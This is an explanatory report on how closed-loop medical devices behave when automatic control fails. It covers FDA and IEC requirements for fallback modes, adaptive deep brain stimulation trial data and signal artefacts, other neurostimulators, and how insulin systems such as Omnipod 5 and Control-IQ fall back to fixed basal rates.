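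Handovers are not necessarily rare. In an early trial of a simple on-off controller for blood pressure, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the cuff. At that rate, staff would need to treat handovers as a normal part of using the device.

An example with invented numbers shows how to check whether a person can take over in time:

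| Step | Time taken | Time since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The device detects the fault and sounds an alarm | 30 seconds | 0:30 |
| Someone notices the alarm | 2 minutes | 2:30 |
| That person changes the treatment | 3 minutes | 5:30 |

If harm begins four minutes after the fault, the person acts a minute and a half too late. Faster detection cannot solve this, because the two human steps take five minutes by themselves. The new treatment also needs time to work. For a norepinephrine infusion that takes another three to five minutes, so the patient may not benefit until 8:30 to 10:30. A handover is safe without a bridge only if

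*detection + noticing + action + time to take effect < time until harm.*

The device must therefore cover the gap by itself. If it starts a backup treatment at 0:30 and the drug takes three minutes to work, the effect arrives at 3:30, with only 30 seconds to spare. If the drug takes five minutes, the backup is also too late, so the pump must not stop at all. It needs to keep running at the last rate or a preset one from the moment of the fault, before anything has detected the problem.

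### What FDA asks of a fallback mode

FDA's September 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers this handover in some detail. Its recommendations aren't binding, and "should" means only that FDA suggests something. The IEC standard uses "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to comply.

Above all, a device in fallback mode should not impede a user who wants to take over treatment. If the mode depends on a user's response, manufacturers should consider how quickly that person can react, whether they can reach the necessary controls, and what training they need. For example, a device that sounds an alarm would still impede the night nurse if she didn't have the password needed to change the dose.

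FDA also recommends clear entrance and exit criteria. Entrance criteria are the information the device needs before automatic control begins, such as data about the patient and the state of the equipment. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends, including the patient's condition and the treatment already delivered.

The guidance's example of a drug pump that loses its sensor illustrates much of this:

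1. The pump notifies the user and switches to its predetermined open-loop rate.
2. The screen shows the current mode, the reason for the change and how to fix the problem.
3. It also shows the amount of drug delivered under automatic control and the history of the patient's vital signs, so that the user can decide what to do next.
4. Before automatic control resumes, the device asks the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime.

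Step 2 protects against mode confusion, in which staff think automatic control is running when it isn't. FDA wants the screen to clearly show current and past modes, because a nurse who arrives an hour later needs to know that the dose has been held constant since the fault. Ideally, the user gets some warning before the fallback starts. FDA recommends telling users when the device is approaching its safe operating limits and training them to recognise when this is happening.

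The right limits on delivery depend on the treatment. For drugs, FDA suggests staying within the maximum rate on the label. A machine that mixes oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in air. A limit on the total dose works only if the device counts doses given by hand, which is one reason for step 4.

An alarm needs more than a message on a screen. FDA treats any alert meant to control a risk as an alarm and refers manufacturers to the alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8. So if safety depends on a message bringing a nurse to the bedside, the manufacturer has to evaluate that message as part of the alarm system.

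The device should keep a log that lets investigators find the cause of a failure. FDA suggests recording every change of mode, including entry into a fallback mode, along with the user's inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. If a pump ran at a constant rate for an hour before a patient was harmed, the log should show whether the algorithm or the fallback set that rate.

### What IEC 60601-1-10 adds

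FDA recommends following clause 8.2.2.3 of the standard, which covers fallback modes. Several other IEC requirements also affect fallback design. Manufacturers must describe the controller's modes of operation. The device must display the current target, the controller's output, the variable under control and any other patient measurement the controller uses, and it must provide a way to log these values. This minimum list does not include changes of mode, so FDA's advice on logging goes further.

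According to Johner Institute's *closed loop systems*, the standard requires alarms if a fallback is necessary. Manufacturers must also specify how the device should behave normally and in the worst case, analyse disturbances, and limit quantities such as the heat delivered to a patient where necessary. These requirements leave the choice of fallback to the manufacturer, which makes sense because the standard covers both anaesthetic machines and baby incubators, and no single fallback would be safe for both.

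### Treatment that has not yet taken effect

The amount of drug delivered is important in a handover because some of it may not have acted yet. Suppose that half of a dose's remaining effect is used up every *h* hours. If the patient received doses *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the amount still to act at time *t* is

*A*(*t*) = Σ *d*ᵢ × 2^(−(*t* − *t*ᵢ)/*h*).

Suppose *h* is one hour and the preset rate is zero. The device gives 4 units at 1 pm and 2 units at 2 pm, and then the sensor disconnects. At 2 pm, half of the first dose and all of the second have yet to act, or 2 + 2 = 4 units. A nurse decides that the patient needs 6 units from then on, so the correct extra dose is 2 units. If the screen shows only the current rate, the nurse may give all 6, leaving 10 units still to act instead of 6.

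The opposite problem arises when automatic control resumes. Suppose the nurse gave the correct 2 units and reconnects the sensor at 3 pm. Each of the three doses then has 1 unit still to act, for a total of 3 units. A controller that counts only its own doses will calculate 2 units and may give 1 unit too many. Asking the user to enter manual doses prevents this if the user remembers them all.

Patients absorb and clear drugs at different speeds, so this formula gives only a rough estimate of the remaining effect, but a rough estimate is much more useful than none. The estimate also matters when choosing the preset rate, because a rate that is harmless on an ordinary day may be too high just after a large automatic dose. Also, if the controller still holds accumulated error from before the fault, its first automatic dose may respond to a problem that the nurse has already treated.

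### Testing a fallback before sale

Engineers can test a fallback mode by deliberately causing the fault that should trigger it, a method known as fault injection. FDA recommends checking the device's response to sensor noise, missing readings, actuator failure and worst-case delivery rates. It also recommends testing the finished device under the worst conditions likely in clinical use.

Much of this testing can take place on simulated patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a typical procedure, in which engineers build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the body, vary its parameters over a wide range to create many synthetic patients, and test the controller on each one. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, which presents a model for testing automated fluid treatment, explains that simulation is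 useful because data from limited animal and clinical studies may not be comprehensive enough. Engineers can also simulate a sensor disconnecting from a patient in shock many times, at different moments, which would be unethical to test on hundreds of real patients.

The simulation has to include bad sensor readings. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* notes that clinical staff may recognise and ignore a false reading, whereas a closed-loop controller will accept it. If the simulated sensor never fails, the test cannot show whether a false reading would trigger the fallback.

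The patient model can also be wrong. FDA expects that the model used to evaluate a device will generally differ from the one used to design its controller, perhaps by covering a wider range of physiological responses. Otherwise the test may only confirm the designers' assumptions. IEC requires manufacturers to justify their patient models and identify their limitations, and acknowledges that it may be impracticable to model the full range of human variation.

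Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real device to a simulated patient in real time. Test equipment measures what the pump delivers and sends the amount to the patient model. A signal generator then turns the simulated response into an input for the device's sensor. Engineers can disconnect that input and time how long the pump takes to enter its fallback mode. The equipment may add delays, so FDA recommends measuring them and allowing for them in the analysis. When the margin is as small as the 30 seconds in the timing example, an unnoticed delay could change the result.

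These tests can show that the pump switches mode, but not that a tired nurse will then respond correctly. If a fallback requires a user's response, FDA says manufacturers should verify that users can perform the task. If the instructions rely on a user to recognise danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Test participants should receive the same kind of training as real users, since extra coaching would inflate the results. Simulated use may be enough, but some errors appear only in real use. FDA therefore recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults and fallback modes.

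Published evidence on how quickly people take over is weak. Felippe and colleagues found that studies of automated blood-pressure control often describe this delay without measuring it. In the timing example, the two human steps took five of the five and a half minutes, so manufacturers may have the least evidence about the longest part of the handover.

### Learned controllers and implants

FDA's guidance is less complete for machine learning and for implants. Its general advice on alarms, logs and handover is still useful for a learned controller. But it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, such as how unfamiliar a patient's data must be before a fallback should take over from the controller.

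FDA says that parts of the guidance may apply to active implants such as pacemakers and neurostimulators, but that manufacturers may also need to address other issues, such as long-term use. Much of the advice assumes a screen and someone nearby who can act on what it shows. A person with an implant may be asleep or hours away from a clinic when automatic control stops. The fallback may then have to treat the patient safely for days, whereas the fallback for a pump in an operating theatre may be needed for only a few minutes.

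## What do closed-loop neurostimulators do when adaptive control stops?

A closed-loop neurostimulator can lose its adaptive control but keep stimulating, or it can stop stimulating. A person with Parkinson's disease who loses only the adaptive control usually returns to a treatment that already worked, whereas losing stimulation can be fatal. Much of the evidence comes from Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation, which uses conventional threshold rules rather than machine learning.

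### Pausing the adaptive mode

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes one way to return to fixed stimulation. Patients who have side effects can pause the adaptive mode on a handheld programmer. In the trial that led to approval, 25 patients had the adaptive mode paused or suspended while clinicians were still adjusting it.

The fixed level is a sensible fallback because continuous stimulation came before adaptive stimulation. Adaptive stimulation is an optional software feature that Medtronic's recent implants already contained, but disabled. A clinician can therefore enable it without surgery in someone who has had the implant for years and whose fixed setting already has a track record.

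However, a pause works only if someone notices a problem and knows what to do. A sleeping patient won't notice, and a patient whose walking gets worse may blame the disease. FDA says the system should not be implanted in patients who can't operate the controller and have no one to help them. Its summary describes no automatic switch to the fixed level when the implant loses its signal. Medtronic assessed the risk that electromagnetic interference would stop the implant from detecting brain activity, and FDA accepted test results showing that this risk was under control. However, the summary doesn't describe the protection.

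### What the stimulation limits do when the signal fails

The threshold rules suggest how the device would respond to a faulty signal if no other check prevented it. If a damaged wire made the recorded signal fall almost to zero, the algorithm would treat the weak signal as a sign that symptoms were under control, reduce stimulation to the lower limit set by the clinician, and keep it there. With the settings typical of the trial, the reduction would take about a quarter of a second in single-threshold mode and about five minutes in dual-threshold mode. Interference that looked like strong brain activity would instead raise stimulation to the upper limit.

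The two limits therefore act as a kind of fallback. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, explain that earlier experimental systems could reduce stimulation to zero, which in at least one study sometimes brought symptoms back. For the Medtronic trial, clinicians chose a lower limit at which each patient still had acceptable relief. The commercial software accepts a lower limit of zero, so this protection depends on the limit the clinician chooses.

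The lower limit is hard to choose correctly. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes eight patients who were moved to the commercial dual-threshold system. The researchers first tested the lower limit while patients were on their usual medication, which masked some of the symptoms. For four of the eight, the limit was too low during the period when the thresholds were not yet tracking brain activity properly, which was close to a natural test of the fallback. Busch and colleagues now recommend finding the lowest effective level with the patient off medication.

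The lower and upper stimulation limits are close together. In the Medtronic trial, the lower limit averaged 2.1 mA and the upper limit about 3 mA. Among the patients in Busch's group who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the gap was only 0.58 mA. A narrow range reduces the harm from a bad signal, but it also limits how much the algorithm can help.

### Heartbeats, footsteps and other false signals

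A plausible but wrong signal is probably a bigger problem than a missing one. *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose surgeons put the stimulator in the left side of his chest to leave his tennis forehand free. The implant picked up his heart's strong electrical activity, which appeared in the recording as regular peaks at 89 a minute. In single-threshold mode, these heartbeats repeatedly triggered stimulation, even though the algorithm was working as designed.

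Clinicians can check in a few minutes whether the heart is contaminating the brain signal. They look for peaks that match the pulse, then ask the patient to raise both arms, which moves the stimulator farther from the heart. If the signal shrinks, some of it was coming from the heart. Long-term recordings are less useful because heart activity and the brain signal both fall at night and rise during the day, so a signal that came largely from the heart would still pass a check for a daily rhythm.

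Movement causes a worse problem because the error can reinforce itself. In one of Busch's patients, walking produced electrical interference that the implant recorded as strong brain activity, and stimulation rose. Too much stimulation can cause involuntary movements (dyskinesia), which produce more interference and can raise stimulation further. The upper limit on stimulation stops this cycle. The team lowered that limit, took the signal only from the less affected side of the brain, and made the algorithm wait 3.6 seconds before responding so that brief bursts of interference would no longer raise stimulation.

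Another stimulator can also be the source. If a patient has two implants, one may sense the other's pulses and adjust to them. Medtronic therefore tells clinicians in its labelling not to use the adaptive mode in patients with more than one stimulator. Excluding these patients avoids the fault, which is a reasonable solution when nobody can reliably detect it.

Even without interference, the loop can stop adapting while appearing to run. At the first follow-up visit in Busch and colleagues' series, stimulation in 6 of the 16 hemispheres was stuck at one of its limits because the thresholds did not suit the patient's signal. The device was in adaptive mode but in practice was delivering a fixed dose that nobody had chosen as the best fixed dose.

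In *Adaptive DBS at Match Point* (2025), Sousa and Tinkhauser argue that adaptive stimulation will always make some mistakes because no brain signal accounts for all of a patient's symptoms. They want designers to define how much error a patient can tolerate, and to make sure that brief periods at the upper or lower stimulation limit are safe and comfortable. This approach seems suitable only for occasional errors, such as interference during a tennis match, and not for a heartbeat, which can corrupt the signal all day. Nobody yet knows how often the algorithm has to be right for patients to do better than on fixed stimulation.

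### What patients lose by going back to fixed stimulation

ADAPT-PD, the trial behind the US approval, helps to estimate how much patients lose under this fallback. It enrolled 85 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who already had the implant and were stable on continuous stimulation. Sixty-eight formed the main group, and the other 17 had directional stimulation. After about a month of continuous stimulation, clinicians spent up to two months setting up the two adaptive modes. Patients who tolerated both modes used each for 30 days in random order, and those who tolerated only one used that one. They could then continue for another ten months.

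Patients kept diaries of their "on" time, the hours when their symptoms were well controlled. A patient counted as a success if their "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia fell by less than two hours a day under adaptive stimulation. According to *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), 79% succeeded in single-threshold mode and 91% in dual-threshold mode. This criterion was lenient, because a patient who lost an hour and a half of good movement every day would have met it. The cut-off also changed after the trial because FDA had found a statistical flaw in the original one, so the result could not be formally tested.

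The hours themselves, from FDA, are more useful:

| Average hours a day | Continuous | Adaptive | Change (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good "on" time, single threshold | 12.24 | 12.87 | +0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Good "on" time, dual threshold | 12.30 | 13.62 | +1.3 ± 0.5 |
| "Off" time, single threshold | 2.77 | 2.09 | −0.7 ± 0.6 |
| "Off" time, dual threshold | 2.83 | 1.26 | −1.6 ± 0.4 |

"Off" time is when symptoms return, and the FDA treats a change of an hour a day as clinically significant. If the results are taken at face value, a patient in dual-threshold mode who fell back to fixed stimulation would lose a little over an hour of good movement a day, while a patient in single-threshold mode might lose nothing. Both would do much better than a patient whose stimulator had stopped.

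Patients could well lose less than the table suggests when adaptive control stops. They knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, and continuous stimulation always came first, so expectation or the passage of time may explain part of the gain. The trial also didn't measure what happened to patients who went back to continuous stimulation. The table leaves out people who tried an adaptive mode and found it unacceptable, 8 of 43 for single threshold and 6 of 46 for dual. Including them lowers the success rates to 64% and 79%. The journal article calls adaptive stimulation effective, but FDA concluded that the trial could not settle whether it works better than continuous stimulation. FDA's reading seems better, because the study was open-label. Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms* reports a blinded, randomised trial of another adaptive system,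 which halved patients' bothersome side effects. Blinding makes that result more credible, but the trial had only four patients.

Two figures for how many people liked the treatment differ widely because of dropouts. FDA reports that 44 of the 45 main-group patients who reached the evaluation phase (98%) chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* counts 43 of all 68 who enrolled (63%). It also notes that anyone who preferred continuous stimulation had to leave the study, which may have made staying more attractive. The lower figure is a better guide for a patient deciding whether to try the treatment.

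Stimulation caused adverse events in 55.7% of patients during adaptive setup, compared with 4.7% during enrolment and the continuous baseline and 28.3% during the evaluation phase. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adaptive mode, since all patients entered the trial with settings that clinicians had already refined, and the trial counted complaints that needed reprogramming as adverse events. Most of these events were fixable, and 142 had resolved by December 2023, 127 of them after clinicians reprogrammed the implant, changed modes or temporarily paused the adaptive mode.

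Patients rarely lost the signal after a successful start. Twelve of the 85 patients failed the initial screening for a usable signal, six of them because of interference, but nobody left the trial because of a lost signal after the evaluation phase began. A programming mistake may be more relevant to fallback design. It switched one patient's implant to continuous stimulation for the whole evaluation phase. If that can happen in a closely monitored trial, an automatic fallback to fixed stimulation could also go unnoticed for weeks unless the device reports it.

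### When the fixed setting goes out of date

The ADAPT-PD patients had a recently tested fixed setting to return to, and their medication was supposed to stay the same until the main evaluation was over. Over five years of adaptive stimulation, however, Parkinson's disease progresses and doctors change the drugs. If the clinic adjusts the adaptive thresholds at each visit but never tests the setting the device uses when adaptive control is paused, the patient's fallback is a stimulation level chosen for an earlier stage of the disease. Preset insulin rates have a similar problem, because good automation can hide a bad setting. No trial has measured how often this happens with brain stimulators, but the mechanism is plausible.

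The adaptive settings need upkeep. Busch and colleagues needed an average of about eight programming visits per patient to reach a satisfactory configuration or give up. In 3 of the 16 hemispheres, the brain signal drifted over several days, so thresholds that had worked stopped working and needed repeated adjustment. One patient went back to continuous stimulation partly because the visits were too much trouble for the likely benefit. Because the thresholds take so much work, clinicians could easily neglect a setting that the patient rarely uses.

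A fallback also has to store settings other than the strength of stimulation, such as its frequency. Before switching to the adaptive mode, one of Busch's patients had been on a reduced frequency of 85 Hz to prevent dyskinesia. Adaptive control let the team return to the standard 125 Hz, which improved the tremor. If adaptive control stopped and the implant stayed at 125 Hz with a constant strength, the dyskinesia might come back, so the safe fallback for this patient is probably the entire old programme.

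Stimulation frequency also matters in freezing of gait, in which patients suddenly can't step forward. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes an experimental system that adjusts stimulation according to how long bursts of brain activity last. At 140 Hz, it did about as well as continuous stimulation. At 60 Hz, both adaptive and continuous stimulation helped with gait and freezing, but overall movement scores were worse than with continuous stimulation at 140 Hz. For these patients, falling back to the wrong frequency would matter more than losing the adaptation.

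### When stimulation stops completely

Losing stimulation itself is much worse than any of these problems. In the battery study by Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues, about one patient in nine needed intensive care after a shutdown. The German guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* cites a review of 434 patients at a single centre. Fifteen had parts of the stimulator removed because of infection and went without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve managed at home, although their movement got much worse. The other three developed withdrawal syndrome and needed intensive care, and two died.

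The two studies aren't directly comparable, because removing an infected implant means months without stimulation, while a flat battery may need only a quick replacement. Each had only three severe cases, too few to give a reliable rate. Together, they still make it hard to defend a stimulator that switches itself off after a sensing error, because this exposes the patient to a small risk of death in response to a common and mild fault.

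Medication often fails as a backup in a true withdrawal syndrome, even though most of these patients took it before surgery and many still do. The guideline describes patients who kept getting worse on more than 3 grams of Parkinson's medication a day. The main treatment is to restart stimulation as soon as possible. After an infection, surgeons normally wait six weeks to three months before implanting a new stimulator, so that the infection doesn't spread to it. In one series of five patients with withdrawal syndrome, surgeons implanted the new stimulators after an average of 23 days, using the other side of the chest and continuous antibiotics. All five patients survived and regained their independence, and none of the new implants became infected.

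It is unclear why some patients develop severe withdrawal and others cope. One theory is that the brain adapts to years of stimulation and comes to depend on it. The guideline's risk factors fit this reasonably well: more than five years with the implant, more than 15 years of disease, older age, and such a good response to stimulation that the patient needs little medication. If the theory is right, the patients whom the device has helped most have the least to fall back on. But these risk factors come from only a few cases, according to the guideline. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues found no clear link between severe withdrawal and how much medication patients had taken before surgery, but they had only three severe cases, too few to be likely to reveal one.

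A fixed stimulation level is no help if the battery is flat, so the guideline calls for battery checks every three to six months and replacement well before the device signals that it is due. Rechargeable implants avoid repeated surgery but need regular charging, typically 15 to 25 minutes a day or 90 minutes a week, and patients with memory problems may forget. Battery life also depends on the adaptive mode. Compared with continuous stimulation, dual-threshold mode extended estimated battery life by 5% in the median ADAPT-PD patient, while single-threshold mode shortened it by 4%, partly because it samples the brain signal more often. Because battery life is less predictable on adaptive stimulation, FDA advises clinicians to use the implant's own estimate for each patient.

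### Epilepsy and spinal cord implants

In other neurostimulators, the effect of losing a signal depends on what the device senses and what it does when it is not responding to a signal. The NeuroPace RNS, which detects seizures with conventional software, records brain activity near the place where a patient's seizures start. It stimulates when it detects a pattern that the clinician has selected. If the electrodes stop recording, the device detects nothing and delivers no stimulation, so its default after a sensing failure is close to "off".

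That is easier to accept than it would be in Parkinson's disease, because the device stimulates only in short bursts anyway and patients normally keep taking their epilepsy drugs. However, a failed sensor looks the same as a month with few seizures, since both produce few detections. A false signal causes unnecessary treatment, which the device limits by capping the number of treatments per event and per day.

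Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain works on a much shorter cycle. Saluda Medical's Evoke system, which uses conventional feedback control, sends a pulse, measures how strongly the nerve fibres in the spinal cord respond, and adjusts the next pulse to keep the response near a target. The adjustment is useful because the spinal cord shifts slightly when a person coughs or bends, so the same pulse can feel much stronger or weaker from one moment to the next.

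If a spinal cord stimulator with simple feedback lost its signal, it would treat the missing response as a sign that the pulse was too weak and wrongly raise the current until it reached a maximum. The brain stimulator would instead lower its output. A spinal cord stimulator therefore needs a firm upper limit and a check that distinguishes a weak response from a missing one.

Fixed output is the natural fallback. The blinded EVOKE trial compared it with closed-loop control by randomly assigning 134 patients to the same system with the feedback on or off. After a year, 83% of those with feedback had at least half their pain relieved, compared with 61% of those on fixed output. Losing the closed loop would therefore leave some patients with much less pain relief, but most would still have a treatment that worked.

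### When the manufacturer stops supporting an implant

All these fallbacks assume that someone can still repair, reprogram or replace the device. That assumption failed for users of the Argus II, a retinal implant made by Second Sight. The device, which did not depend on machine learning, gave blind people limited artificial vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people had received one when the company stopped making it in 2019. The next year, close to insolvency, Second Sight laid off most of its staff, and users had to manage with whatever working equipment and spare parts they could find. If the processor outside the body broke, a user could lose the artificial vision even if the implant still worked.

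Something similar happened to people with a stimulator for cluster headaches, also a conventional device. When its maker, Autonomic Technologies, collapsed in 2019, patients and their doctors lost access to the proprietary software for recalibrating it. Some implants kept working for a time, but doctors could no longer adjust their settings as patients' conditions changed. In an adaptive brain stimulator, the same loss would leave both the thresholds and the fixed fallback level increasingly out of date, and the battery would eventually run down.

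Proposals for continued care mostly try to make patients less dependent on a single company. Manufacturers could pay into insurance or a trust that would fund repairs and removal surgery after a bankruptcy. They could deposit software and technical documents with a third party, which would release them if support ended. Common connector standards would let surgeons attach another company's pulse generator to electrodes already in the brain. This would especially help patients with Parkinson's disease, because the most effective treatment for stimulation withdrawal is a working generator, and a patient in intensive care may not have time to wait for a compatible one.

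## What do automated insulin systems do when the glucose signal or the algorithm drops out?

When the glucose signal is lost, automated insulin systems generally keep delivering background insulin at a fixed rate until readings return. These systems are the most widely used closed-loop treatment. People use them at home, often while asleep, so the fallback has to work for hours without a clinician or an alert user. Their manufacturers publish more about time spent in automatic mode than makers of other closed-loop devices do. The products described here run conventional control software, not machine learning.

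### The sensor, the controller and the pump

A glucose sensor under the skin sends readings by Bluetooth to the pump, and a program called the controller adjusts the insulin dose every five minutes. In three current systems, Insulet's Omnipod 5, Tandem's Control-IQ and Medtronic's SmartGuard, the controller runs on the pump. The Omnipod 5 pump, called a Pod, sticks to the skin and receives readings directly from the sensor. Its phone app is mainly a display and a place to enter meals, so automatic dosing doesn't depend on a working phone.

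Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) advises users to wear the sensor and pump within line of sight of each other, because a poor position on the body can interrupt the radio connection between them.

All three systems are hybrids, in which users still have to request a dose of insulin (a bolus) for each meal. When automation stops, users lose the automatic insulin adjustments between meals and overnight, but they can still dose for food.

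### What the US rule requires

The US rule for these controllers is section 862.1356 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FDA wrote in response to Tandem's 2019 application for Control-IQ. By law, a new type of device starts in Class III, the highest-risk category, but FDA placed these controllers in Class II on condition that manufacturers meet certain "special controls". Later products can reach the market by showing that they meet the same controls and are substantially equivalent to an earlier product. Omnipod 5 did so in 2022 by comparison with Control-IQ.

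The most important control for fallback design in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to document that safe therapy continues when communication with a connected device "is interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption". Their tests must show that the system correctly handles and logs events that occur while communication is down, such as a command, a malfunction or a blocked infusion.

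Reconnection belongs on the list because a dropped link can leave a dose unconfirmed. Suppose a controller on a separate device orders 2 units of insulin and the link drops before the pump confirms delivery. If the controller repeats the order, the patient may get 4 units, and if it doesn't, the patient may get none. The two devices need to compare records before the next dose, and the rule requires the controller to store each command and any confirmation it receives.

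Other controls deal with the rest of the chain:

- The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits.
- Connected devices must share information such as battery level, remaining insulin, sensor life and error conditions.
- The controller may normally take readings only from a sensor, and command only a pump, that FDA has cleared for this kind of use.
- The manufacturer must agree with the makers of connected devices on who investigates complaints and reports injuries.

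The last of these matters because a user may have a pump, a sensor and a phone from three different companies. Without it, each company could blame the others if insulin delivery goes wrong.

The rule doesn't specify a fallback rate, how soon the fallback must start or when an alarm must sound. Manufacturers choose these and justify their choices to FDA, so two compliant systems can behave quite differently.

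### Omnipod 5, from the last reading to the alarm

Omnipod 5 has a fallback state called "Automated: Limited". Suppose the last reading reaches the Pod at 1:00 am. According to Insulet's guide, the system then does the following:

1. At 1:20, after 20 minutes without a reading, it enters Limited. The app's home screen shows the word "Limited".
2. The Pod delivers background insulin at a rate that no longer responds to glucose.
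3. If the algorithm had paused insulin before the signal was lost, the pause continues until 2:00. Insulin then resumes, even though the Pod still has no reading.
4. Also at 2:00, an alarm reports the missing readings. The Pod beeps every hour, and the phone sounds and vibrates every 15 minutes until someone acknowledges the alarm.
5. When a valid reading arrives, full automatic dosing resumes without any action by the user.

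The third step balances two risks. The algorithm probably paused insulin because glucose was low or falling, so restarting immediately could lower it further. But a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for too long can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An hour is a reasonable compromise, although a user whose glucose is still low at 2:00 will start receiving insulin again as the alarm sounds.

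For the first 40 minutes of Limited, only the screen shows the change, so someone asleep won't see it. An earlier alarm would wake people for many gaps that end by themselves. The delay seems acceptable because the fixed rate is close to what an ordinary pump would deliver, but it would be much too long for a blood-pressure drug.

The user may also think the system is working when it isn't. With a Dexcom sensor, readings can still reach the Dexcom app when they no longer reach the Pod, and only the Omnipod app shows that the pump isn't responding to them. A parent who checks a child's glucose on the Dexcom app may see a new number every few minutes and assume that the pump is using it.

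The system uses Limited while a new sensor warms up as well as during faults, so the fallback runs as a normal part of wearing the device. Users get some practice with it, but a badly chosen fallback rate also has more chances to cause problems.

### Choosing the lower of two rates

Omnipod 5 adds a safeguard to the usual return to a preset basal rate. The Pod has a second estimate of the person's needs, an "adaptive rate" that the system calculates at each Pod change from the total insulin used over recent weeks. In Limited, the delivery rate is

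*r* = min(*r*_preset, *r*_adaptive),

where *r*_preset is the rate programmed for that time of day. FDA describes the result as no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin.

An example shows why the lower rate is the better choice. Suppose someone uses 48 units of insulin a day. NHS Forth Valley's *Easy to Start, Easy to Adjust for Optimised Outcome* (2026), a guide to setting up Tandem systems, gives two rules of thumb. The basal rate is half the daily total spread over 24 hours, here 1 unit an hour. One unit lowers glucose by 1,700 divided by the daily total, here about 35 mg/dL. Suppose also that the preset rate is out of date by 0.3 units an hour, the adaptive rate is correct, and the signal is lost for eight hours overnight, when glucose starts at a healthy 120 mg/dL.

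| Preset rate | Glucose after 8 hours on the preset rate | Glucose after 8 hours on the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 units an hour (too high) | About 35 mg/dL | About 120 mg/dL |
| 0.7 units an hour (too low) | About 205 mg/dL | About 205 mg/dL |

These figures are rough, because the body resists a fall in glucose and the rules of thumb don't fit everyone. But although the two errors are the same size, ending the night at 205 is undesirable, while ending it at 35 can cause a seizure. Using the lower rate prevents the dangerous error but not the milder one. It doesn't help if both rates are too high, for example after unusually hard exercise.

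The preset rate is especially easy to neglect on Omnipod 5 because, according to Insulet, changing it doesn't affect the algorithm in automatic mode. But the rate also matters when someone hasn't used a Pod for 30 days or more. The system then has no recent history, so it estimates daily insulin from the preset programme and places an extra limit on how much the first Pod can deliver.

Control-IQ relies more on the preset rate. According to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem T:Slim X2 Control IQ supplement*, the system keeps to the user's programmed settings while predicted glucose is between 6.3 and 8.9 mmol/L (about 113 to 160 mg/dL). It increases basal insulin above that range and can give a correction bolus above 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL). A poor preset rate is therefore likely to affect everyday control, which gives the clinic a chance to notice it before the signal fails. The disadvantage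 is that the fallback has the same mistake.

Pregnancy makes the preset rate harder to keep correct. FDA extended the current version, Control-IQ+, to pregnant women with type 1 diabetes in April 2026. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the FDA summary, describes a trial in which basal rates and other settings generally became more aggressive as pregnancy advanced. A fallback rate set in early pregnancy would be too low a few months later. After birth, when insulin needs drop sharply, the late-pregnancy rate would be dangerously high until someone changed it.

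### Keeping a simpler safeguard in manual mode

A pump can lose its main algorithm and still have a working sensor. For manual mode, Medtronic's system has a simpler program called Predictive Low Glucose technology. The user sets a low limit between 50 and 90 mg/dL. The program can stop insulin when glucose reaches that limit, or when it predicts that glucose will do so within 30 minutes. It also cancels any bolus in progress.

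Each suspension lasts at least 30 minutes and at most two hours, according to the clearance document republished by Innolitics. The pump then restarts insulin automatically, though the user can restart it sooner. The two-hour maximum limits the harm from a false low reading. It also applies to real lows, so insulin may resume before glucose has recovered if the person has had no carbohydrate.

This is a fairly pure example of graceful degradation. With both the algorithm and the sensor, the system can raise and lower insulin delivery. In manual mode with a sensor, it can only stop and restart delivery. Without a sensor, it can't do even that automatically, because the program has no glucose readings to act on.

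### How much time users spend outside automatic mode

In the main trial of Omnipod 5, 112 children and 128 adolescents and adults used the system for three months. Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology* (2022), a copy of FDA's decision summary, reports that children spent 95.2% of the time in automatic mode and the older group 94.8%, which leaves a little over an hour a day outside it. A person one standard deviation below the older group's average would have spent about 2.7 hours a day in manual mode. The Tandem setup guide gives clinicians a goal of more than 90% of time in automation, which allows up to 2.4 hours a day without it.

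The trial figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Participants had training and regular contact with a study team, and about nine in ten had used a pump before. The figure may also count some fallback time as automatic, because Insulet classes Limited as a state of automatic mode and FDA's table doesn't list it separately. A better measure would be the share of time the pump spent adjusting insulin to a current glucose reading.

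A clinic can examine individual patients more closely. Glooko's *How do I view the system details data from my Omnipod 5* describes reports that show which modes delivered insulin over a chosen period. A patient who spends every night in manual mode needs different help from one who leaves automatic mode for an hour during exercise, even if their weekly totals are similar.

Omnipod 5's design gives users several reasons to leave automatic mode. They can't pause insulin themselves or set a temporary basal rate in that mode, so anyone who wants to do either has to switch to manual. Insulet also tells users to switch if they think the sensor is inaccurate. The system returns from Limited automatically, but to return from manual mode the user must cancel any temporary rate or extended bolus, then open a menu and switch back. Users may therefore stay in manual mode long after their reason for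 switching has gone.

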